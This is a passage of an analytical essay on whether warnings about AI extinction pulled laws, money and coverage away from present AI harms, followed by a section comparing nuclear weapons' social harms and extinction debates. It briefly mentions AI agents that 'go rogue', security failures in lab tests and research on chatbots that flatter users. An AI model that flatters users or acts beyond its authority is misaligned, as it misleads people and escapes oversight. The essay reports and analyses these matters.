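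Alexander's apparent contempt may have little to do with a shortage of worry. He reads about both subjects and has decided that one matters less. But specialists also have to divide a fixed number of working hours. A doctoral student who spends five years on how to stop a superintelligence from deceiving its makers will not spend them on facial recognition. This takes a researcher away from facial recognition only if she would otherwise have studied it. Alexander's reasoning about donors suggests that she would probably have studied pandemics or nuclear war instead.

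## Whether laws, money and news coverage moved away from present harms

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. A senator could spend time on superintelligence hearings while worrying about biased software as much as ever, so surveys of readers can't test her claim, but we can check records of laws and budgets.

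### The first count

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, complained in late 2023 that people on both sides were making confident claims about distraction without looking at evidence. He examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. He disclosed that his work was closer to the side that worries about extinction.

Grunewald's best evidence that present harms were not being crowded out was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It came five months after the Statement on AI Risk and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini herself called it comprehensive. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international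 bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker evidence than the order, because the organisers of an international meeting have good reason to pick problems that no country can solve alone.

For the Google searches he used a statistical model, roughly

interest in a topic = a + b × (interest in extinction) + c × (interest in AI) + everything else

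where b is the effect he wanted. If b is negative, searches about extinction go with fewer searches about the topic, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Measured in standard deviations, b was +0.2 for "algorithmic bias", which he could not distinguish from zero, +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and −0.3 for "copyright". He named copyright as the one possible exception to his finding that present harms had lost nothing. But the range for "AI ethics" also lay wholly below zero, from −0.24 to −0.02, so there were two exceptions, though the second was very small.

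The model works only if nothing in "everything else" drives both kinds of search. If witnesses at a Senate hearing talked about both extinction and discrimination, searches for both would rise, but the rise in searches about discrimination would be counted in the model as an effect of attention to extinction. This kind of error hides any distraction, so Grunewald was right to call this evidence weak.

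Critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before, and their funders kept supporting them. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Some of the other grants listed by one writer on this question may have been decided before the alarm about extinction began. Among his comparisons with other causes, he was least sure about environmentalism, where he suspected that people who care mainly about lost habitats do complain about climate change getting all the attention.

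Grunewald concluded that talk of extinction had probably not taken attention or resources from present harms "so far". He had only a few months of data, and laws and budgets take years to change.

### Which rules governments delayed

The order that was his best evidence is no longer in force. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its provisions on both dangerous models and bias.

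The European Union's AI Act is a better test because it contains both kinds of rule. Its "high-risk" duties target present harms. They cover systems that, for example, sort CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

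The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, get access to models for testing, and fine a company 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over such models.

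On the day that job applicants were supposed to gain protection from biased software, the Commission instead gained power over the makers of advanced models. Someone who believed that talk of extinction distracts from present harms would have predicted this.

The official reasons for the delay were practical and economic, and did not include the risk of extinction. The main reason, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, was that the harmonised standards for high-risk AI were late. These are detailed technical specifications that companies normally follow to show that they comply with European product rules. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that the Commission wanted to make European firms more competitive. The Commission estimated that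 the new timetable would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros.

The lobbying is consistent with the official reasons for the delay, which on their own could be excuses. Niestadt reports that business groups asked for the high-risk duties to start later, while charities and members of the public opposed this. A rule is easier to delay when many companies object to it, and these duties would have applied to every bank, school or employer that used a high-risk system. The duties for the most advanced models apply to only a handful of developers, most of which had already signed a voluntary code.

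The European Commission points out that the Act had always given developers a year to comply before enforcement began, so the start date for the Commission's powers was also not a response to the mood of 2026. The same Omnibus added protection against one present harm. According to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Musk's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal by undressing people in photographs. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause.

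American states have passed both kinds of law, often within weeks of each other.

| Rule | Main target | What happened | Reason given for delay or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Present harms | Postponed by 16 months or, for products, 12 | Late standards, cost to business |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Both | Began in August 2026, as planned | |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Present harms | Added in 2026 | |
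| California SB 1047, safety plans for large models | Catastrophe | Vetoed in September 2024 | Ignored how and where people use a model |
| California SB 53, a lighter successor | Catastrophe | Signed in September 2025 | |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Present harms | Signed in October 2025 | |
| California SB 7, automated decisions at work | Present harms | Vetoed in October 2025 | Too broad |
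| Illinois ban on therapy by chatbot | Present harms | Signed in August 2025 | |
| Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in hiring | Present harms | In force since January 2026 | |
| New York RAISE Act, safety rules for large developers | Catastrophe | Signed in December 2025 | |

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Two weeks after signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New York already had a similar chatbot requirement when it passed the RAISE Act, its own law against AI catastrophes. That both states passed both kinds of law suggests that legislators can address catastrophic risks without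 neglecting present harms.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He complained that it would burden businesses using even the most innocuous tools. A year earlier he had rejected SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He was using present harms to argue against a law on catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction claim describes.

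The dates also count against the charge. European negotiators agreed the high-risk duties in December 2023, when alarm about extinction was at its first peak. By February 2025, politicians had lost interest in the subject. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomes their shift away from existential risk at that month's AI summit in Paris, arguing that limited resources should go to urgent harms first. (Meta is a donor to Brookings.) If talk of extinction had been holding back protection against present harms, that protection should have improved when the talk died down. Instead, Trump had just revoked Biden's order, Britain dropped bias from its institute's work within days of the summit, and the Commission proposed its delay in November.

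Both kinds of protection were losing ground, probably to the wish for economic growth and for a lead over other countries. There was also open hostility in the United States, where Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

### What Britain dropped

The critics' case is strongest in Britain, where one institution was responsible for both kinds of risk until a minister removed one from its remit.

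Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Sunak promised it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The science department's plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), lists four areas for early tests: abilities that criminals could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

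On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and quoted Kyle as saying its work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on".

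That was at best half true. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, describes the original institute as a response to chemical and biological weapons and to loss of control, which is a fair account of its emphasis. But the plan also covered discrimination, which was later removed.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their sellers claim) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Challenge, a grant competition that began in 2023, paid out a little over 465,000 pounds in total, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The AI Security Institute gets 66 million pounds a year, about 140 times as much.

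The department had also just broken up its own unit for this kind of work, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Sunak's government had named it among the bodies whose work on social harms the new institute would build on. Its staff announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), published three weeks before the institute was renamed, that they were moving to other teams. Those who worked on AI assurance went to the AI Opportunities Unit, whose purpose is to get more of the economy using AI.

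Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned". He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with the harms it had cut from its own AI institute's work, and he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. His concern was justified, and a grant competition worth 465,000 pounds was a poor response to it.

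The government's stated reasons for the cut suggest that fear of extinction was not the main cause. It said that it wanted to protect national security, fight crime and help the economy grow. The crimes it named, fraud and child sexual abuse, are present harms, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Kyle's letter does mention risks that might come "from the models themselves", but only near the end, after weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

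People who worry about losing control of AI also disliked the change. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) described a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", because "security" suggests an enemy, while a system can also fail without one. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of tech companies, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025).

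American politics is another possible cause. The Independent notes that Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. At the summit, Vice-President JD Vance had attacked both "hand-wringing about safety" and ideological bias in AI. Critics of the original institute had not been asking it to regulate speech, so it is odd that the British government made a point of promising that it wouldn't. The promise makes more sense if it was partly meant for the US government.

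Sunak founded the institute because of fears about advanced AI. Without those fears, Britain would probably have had no institute to test models for discrimination, only the small ethics centre that already existed. On this view, the institute took on work on bias because of the fear of catastrophe and later dropped it. The critics' best reply is that this work was never secure. The government built the institute around dangerous models and added bias as an extra topic, so bias was the easiest thing to remove when the government wanted to cut the list.

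The AI Security Institute has kept some of its work on social effects, including studies of how AI could influence people's views and how society can adapt to AI. In April 2026, its staff published research on chatbots that flatter their users.

### Where the money goes

Britain's budget of October 2026 widened the gap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an extra 120 million pounds for the AI Security Institute and 165 million for protection against biological threats. The AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs and living standards, got 23 million over three years. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts AI security at more than 415 million pounds of a package worth more than 700 million. Its list of highlights includes no item labelled as funding for work on discrimination or surveillance.

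But most of the security money is not for preventing extinction. It includes 60 million pounds for a "cyber shield" and 70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer networks, and both would be useful against ordinary criminals. The spending most related to fears of losing control of AI is the institute's share and the 40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

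The money also followed real incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects it with the security failures during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. A government could spend money in response to these incidents without believing that AI could kill everyone.

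Comparing budgets by their labels also makes work on present harms look less well funded than it is. RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, has 35 million pounds of public money, which is about half of what the institute gets in a single year but 75 times the size of the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Much other work on present harms isn't labelled as AI spending. When a regulator investigates a landlord's discriminatory software, or an employment tribunal hears a case about an automated dismissal, the money comes from an ordinary budget. No existing regulator or court handles loss of control in this way, so nearly everything a government spends on it is labelled as new AI money.

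Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have stopped private donors from funding work on present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a fund with $500 million to spend over five years on subjects such as work, education and democracy. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Neither figure is a total for its field, and much of what Humanity AI pays for may have little to do with harm.

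These figures don't show what donors would have done without the warnings. If a foundation raised its grants for studying bias to ten million dollars but would otherwise have raised them to fifteen million, the warnings cost the field five million even though its funding grew.

### What the newspapers print

The most useful count of news stories predates the autumn of 2026. Mowafak Allaham and two colleagues (2025) sorted AI news from 27 countries by the kind of risk it described. Risks to society were the most common, followed by risks to people's legal rights. Existential risks came fifth out of six, ahead of only environmental risks. At least up to then, coverage of extinction was not displacing coverage of other dangers.

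September 2026 may have been different. The 110 million views of Coxon's post show how widely his warning spread, but they don't show what people would otherwise have read. To find out, researchers would need to count stories about deepfakes, wrongful arrests and layoffs in the weeks before and after 8 September.

Such a count would have to allow for other events. Suppose newspapers ran 200 stories a week about AI and jobs before Coxon resigned and 170 afterwards, a fall of 15 per cent, while stories about work unrelated to AI fell from 400 to 380, or 5 per cent, because an election or a storm took up space. The alarm could then be responsible for a fall of about 10 per cent. Coxon's resignation suits this method because he did not time it to follow a lull in news about discrimination. But Amodei called for a slowdown four days later and Trump began posting two days after that, so the count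 would measure the effect of the whole quarrel.

The critics got news coverage in those weeks, but much of what they said was about extinction, because everybody else was discussing it. Even Gebru's remarks about weapons and layoffs came in the middle of an argument against the extinction claim. It would therefore be misleading to use a simple count of mentions as evidence that present harms gained attention.

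### Who chooses the question

This is the most serious form of the distraction charge, and rising totals don't answer it. Someone can get more attention than before and still lose control over what is discussed. If a parliamentary committee asks how to keep control of advanced AI, an expert on welfare algorithms may get to testify, but she has to present her subject as a minor case of somebody else's. The committee's question also determines what counts as a solution. Testing a model before its release is a sensible way to find out what it could do, but a poor way to judge whether a city should let software decide who gets housing benefit, because the harm depends on how the city uses the software and whether people can appeal.

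In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) makes a careful version of this argument. She is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who regards existential risk as a legitimate research topic, but she objects that politicians, journalists and entrepreneurs now use "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction. She thinks this persuades the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and makes practical lawmakers suspicious of the whole subject because it sounds like science fiction. She wants governments to regulate AI as they do aircraft and medicines, with reports of near misses, continuous monitoring and standards that improve after each failure.

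She and Balint Gyevnar also reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways of making systems safer. This supports her view that the public picture of AI safety is wrong. It also means that extinction had not become the main subject of the research by then, so the harm she describes would have to come through politics and the press.

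The British institute fits her argument in one respect. Its founders chose to study what the most advanced models can do, and it has kept that focus through a change of government, a change of name and, in July 2026, the abolition of the department it belonged to. The EU fits her argument less well. Its legislators began with the uses of AI that affect people's rights, as the critics wanted, and added most of the rules for general-purpose models later. They have since delayed the rules on those uses to save businesses money.

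Power over the agenda is hard to measure, but researchers could count which witnesses legislators invite and record who speaks first and what the first question is. They could also compare early drafts of a law with the final text to see whether a section on discrimination shrank as one on catastrophe grew. A memo showing that Kyle's department thought the institute needed its bias researchers for work on loss of control would be better evidence than headlines that concern about catastrophe displaced work on present harms. If a memo showed instead that the department wanted to please Washington, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

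Staff time would be another good measure. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but its public description doesn't give the numbers working on influence and social effects and on cyberattacks. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar's figures don't cover the doctoral students who chose their subjects after spring 2023, many of whom are only now publishing their first work.

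## How nuclear weapons are both a social problem and a threat to everyone

Nuclear weapons began to harm people before anyone used one in war. Miners, soldiers, farmers and islanders fell ill because their own governments, or governments that ruled them, built and tested bombs. The same weapons also made respected scientists fear for the whole human race.

### Miners, downwinders and islanders

Between 1944 and 1986, companies dug nearly 30 million tons of uranium ore on Navajo land in the American south-west, much of it for US nuclear weapons. The mines had little ventilation, so the miners breathed radon, a radioactive gas. The US Public Health Service began to study uranium miners in 1950 but did not tell them about the danger. By 1990, white miners in the study had died of lung cancer about six times as often as expected, and Navajo miners more than three times as often.

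The United States exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada from 1951 to 1962. Radioactive iodine drifted onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Figures from the National Cancer Institute imply that the fallout caused between 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer across the country, most of them treatable.

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, more than 100 of them above ground. Kazakhstan says the radiation reached about 1.5 million people. A 1992 law promised them compensation and benefits, mostly small.

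The United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it then governed. The worst was Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the force was 15 million. White ash fell on the people of Rongelap, more than 150 kilometres away, and children played in it. The Americans moved the islanders out two days later and in 1957 took them back to land that was still contaminated. A tribunal later awarded Marshall Islanders more than 2 billion dollars, but the United States had set up a fund of only 150 million, so most of the award remains unpaid.

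Americans did somewhat better, because the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 covers people who lived downwind of the tests, people who took part in them, and uranium workers. The journalist Silversmith reports that claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. According to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date* (2026), the government had approved about 49,700 claims, worth $3.2 billion, by 13 July 2026. Some claimants would have fallen ill anyway, and many sick people died without applying, so the number of approved claims doesn't measure the number of victims.

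Under the old rules, the government refused 4,286 claims from miners, more than a third of those it decided, and for years it paid nobody who had started mining after 1971. Congress let the scheme lapse in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025. Native News Online reports that the new law covers miners who worked up to 1990 and people downwind in New Mexico, who had been waiting since the first atomic bomb exploded there in 1945. The government has refused only five claims under the new law, but more than 35,000 people are waiting for an answer.

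### How institutions create the danger

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that America's nuclear forces would cost 946 billion dollars over ten years. The compensation scheme's total payments to date would cover less than two weeks of that spending. This spending creates jobs and contracts that politicians want to protect, and it commits their successors to the weapons it buys. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the military expects to keep its new Sentinel missile in service until about 2075.

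Alliances can turn a local quarrel into a nuclear one. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to protect an ally and partly to answer American missiles in Turkey, a NATO member. Secrecy made the crisis worse. American crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

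The command system also creates risk, because leaders who fear losing their missiles in a surprise attack give themselves only minutes to decide whether to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight as launches.

Nobody in either story wanted a catastrophe. The danger came from promises, budgets, secrets and short deadlines, which are social arrangements that governments can change. The number of warheads worldwide fell from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 at the time of the review *Extinction of the human species*.

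Secrecy and national security also hurt people who were already ill. In 1984 a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by Navajo miners against the government. It held that officials who chose not to warn the miners had made a policy judgement, for which nobody could sue them.

### Setting fire to the air

The fear that nuclear weapons could cause extinction first arose in 1942, when Edward Teller, who later worked on the hydrogen bomb, asked whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than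 to risk it.

Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, calculated that the first bomb would not be hot or dense enough to set the air on fire. But according to Physics Today, the physicists could not rule this out, because nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would react. When the bomb went off on 16 July 1945, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought for a moment that the air had caught fire.

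Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the full argument in a secret report the following year. They compared the energy that burning air would lose with the energy it would gain:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

The reaction dies out as long as the factor stays above 1. They calculated that the factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce. Even with a far larger bomb, the hot electrons would lose so much energy to light that the reaction would stop. They still wanted more work done because they had few experiments to rely on.

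Bethe (1946) took the question to the public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where he called the concern "very well taken" before answering it. Physicists had taken a claim of extinction seriously, found the quantity it depended on, and shown that it was false, which is about the best outcome for such a claim. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that the same community miscalculated the force of Castle Bravo by a factor of 2.5 because it ignored a reaction in one form of lithium. It got the more important answer right, but no one could have known which answer to trust from its confidence alone.

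### From fallout to soot

Castle Bravo made fallout the next great fear. The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of it in his BBC broadcast "Man's Peril" on 23 December 1954, as McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts. The following July he published *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), a joint statement that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. They wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They cited as evidence the radioactive dust that had sickened Japanese fishermen near Bikini, but did not mention the people of Rongelap, on whom the same dust had fallen.

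The argument from fallout now looks weak. Fallout could kill vast numbers of people who lacked shelter, but it would spread too unevenly and fade too fast to kill everyone. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops tenfold each time its age increases sevenfold, so two days after an explosion the dose rate is a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks it is a thousandth. In 1975 America's National Academy of Sciences concluded that humanity would survive a war fought with about half of the world's nuclear weapons.

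That conclusion did not account for smoke. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published "Nuclear Winter" in Science. They calculated that smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze the middle of continents, even in summer. In the same issue, a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

The first model of nuclear winter was crude and treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans to warm it or winds to move the heat. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better model in 1986, they found milder cooling and rated the chance of apocalypse as vanishingly low. Ross says the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a war between the superpowers would be a global catastrophe.

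Heat from a nuclear explosion ignites whatever will burn, while the blast breaks buildings open and starts more fires. If enough fires merge, they become a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends a column of smoke high into the sky. The black soot in the smoke matters most. Below about 12 kilometres, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which lies above that, has no rain, and sunlight heats the soot there and makes it rise further, so it can stay up for years and spread around the world.

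The quantity that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, with 200 kilograms of fuel on every square metre. That makes 260 million tonnes of fuel. If 2 per cent of it becomes soot, the fires produce 5.2 million tonnes of soot. If 80 per cent of that soot rises above the weather, 4.2 million tonnes will dim sunlight for years. If only 5 per cent rises that high, just 260,000 tonnes will be up there and the climate will barely change.

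Joshua Coupe, who ran such simulations at Rutgers University, told Eos that a very large nuclear war would reduce sunlight at the ground by about 75 per cent and temperatures by almost 10°C. Rainfall would drop by more than half. Crops would then ripen too late or die of frost, and countries with grain to spare would probably stop selling it.

### How many people would starve

In a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues at Rutgers and elsewhere extended the calculation to food supplies. They simulated how six different amounts of soot would affect the climate, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many calories would remain in each country. The first five cases in the table are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

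| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Size of each (thousand tonnes of TNT) | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

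In every case, hunger kills far more people than the bombs do, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war. For example, a war between India and Pakistan could cause people in Africa to starve.

The last column depends heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops, that farmers keep feeding half of their usual grain to animals, and that each country gives enough food to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. If people instead shared food equally around the world, wasted none and ate all the crops they now feed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. At 150 million tonnes, harvests of the main crops would fall by about 90 per cent, and there would not be enough food for everyone however people shared it.

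### The dispute over the smoke

By contrast, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, found no nuclear winter in any of their simulations of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small warheads. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire as well as the climate. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million in earlier work, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it.

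When they put 5 million tonnes of soot straight into the upper air, as earlier researchers had done, their climate model showed about as much global cooling as the others. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about what soot would do once it was there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb.

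Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers who works with Xia, objected that the Los Alamos team had used too little fuel, too much wind and too short a simulation. They had based their city on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn per square metre than the middle of Karachi or Mumbai. He also said they had left out the heat that water vapour gives off when it condenses into cloud, which would push the smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the team responded with new simulations using different amounts of fuel, and said their surface wind was slow enough for a firestorm. They agreed that the missing heat needed more work, which was a large concession because the whole result depends on how high the smoke goes.

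A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled individual plumes and found that the outcome depended on how much fuel the fires had. This roughly agrees with the arithmetic above. A fierce fire in a dense city might cool the world, but a fire in a spread-out concrete city might not, and nobody has made a good inventory of what would burn.

Ross stresses that the two sides have different employers. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly do not. A country's threat to strike first would be much less believable if the resulting nuclear winter would starve its own people, so laboratories that design nuclear weapons might prefer that nobody expected such a winter. Ross favours the civilian scientists, but he admits that they weren't neutral either. Sagan plainly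 hoped that nuclear winter would discourage a first strike, and Teller called him a "propagandizer". These interests are a good reason to have a third party check the fire models.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, did not settle the dispute over those effects. The committee did no new modelling and had no mandate to study fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and that the steps involving fires and human behaviour are the least certain. It recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

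It also described a large war, with 2,000 warheads, as plausible. Xia and colleagues' worst case has more than twice as many warheads, so its toll of 5.3 billion deaths is near the upper limit of what today's arsenals could do. Newspapers exaggerate when they quote that figure as the likely result of a nuclear war.

### Whether everyone would die

None of this research implies that everyone would die. Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, about a billion of the 6.7 billion people would survive both the bombs and the starvation.

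Their count stops after two years, though the cold would last about ten, and they left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. More people would certainly die later. But unlike a poison gas, famine eases as people die, because the remaining food is shared among fewer people. Some people would therefore survive unless food production fell to almost nothing everywhere at once.

In the models, nuclear war doesn't kill everyone. Australia could still grow wheat in the worst case, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both could expect a great many refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates that New Zealand could feed its people without any trade by growing hardy crops such as wheat and carrots, if it planted far more of them than it does now. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks at foods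 that need little or no sunlight, which could keep more people alive if enough industry survived to make them. The RAND study concluded that a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover, and Australia and New Zealand have millions of people.

*Extinction of the human species* also concludes that nuclear war "appears unlikely to bring about extinction directly". Ord puts the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. His figure includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his estimate for extinction must be lower. It is a personal judgement, and much of it reflects the chance that scientists have missed something, as they overlooked the effects of smoke for decades after Hiroshima.

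Some people still claim that nuclear war would kill everyone. In 2024 the United Nations set up a panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war, and UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the panel will report in 2027. Its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. He knows first-hand what the weapons do to people, but current research does not support his conclusion, and he announced it two years before his panel was due to finish.

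Nuclear weapons threaten everyone in the sense that no country is safe from the famine a nuclear war could cause, and in the worst case most people alive would die. They probably wouldn't kill everyone, but admitting this does very little to weaken the case against them.

### The charge that nuclear alarm is exaggerated

Critics of nuclear alarm made many of the same arguments that critics of AI alarm make now. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, made the fullest case in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He thinks that people have exaggerated the power and importance of nuclear weapons since 1945, and he collects failed predictions about them. For example, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years.

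Mueller is right about Snow. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the world would have had only a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for 77 years. But at 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war so far is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. The near misses of 1962 and 1983 are also some evidence of that risk.

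His argument about nuclear terrorism is weaker. He divides a terrorist plot into 20 steps and calculates that, with a 50% chance of success at each step, the plot would succeed about once in a million attempts. Multiplying so many guesses together can make success look far too unlikely.

Mueller's most serious charge is that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have killed more people than the spread itself. Fear that Iraq would get a nuclear weapon helped to justify the invasion of 2003, which led to the deaths of well over 100,000 Iraqis, and inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear forces had also cost the United States about 5.5 trillion dollars by 1996, according to the Brookings study *Atomic Audit*.

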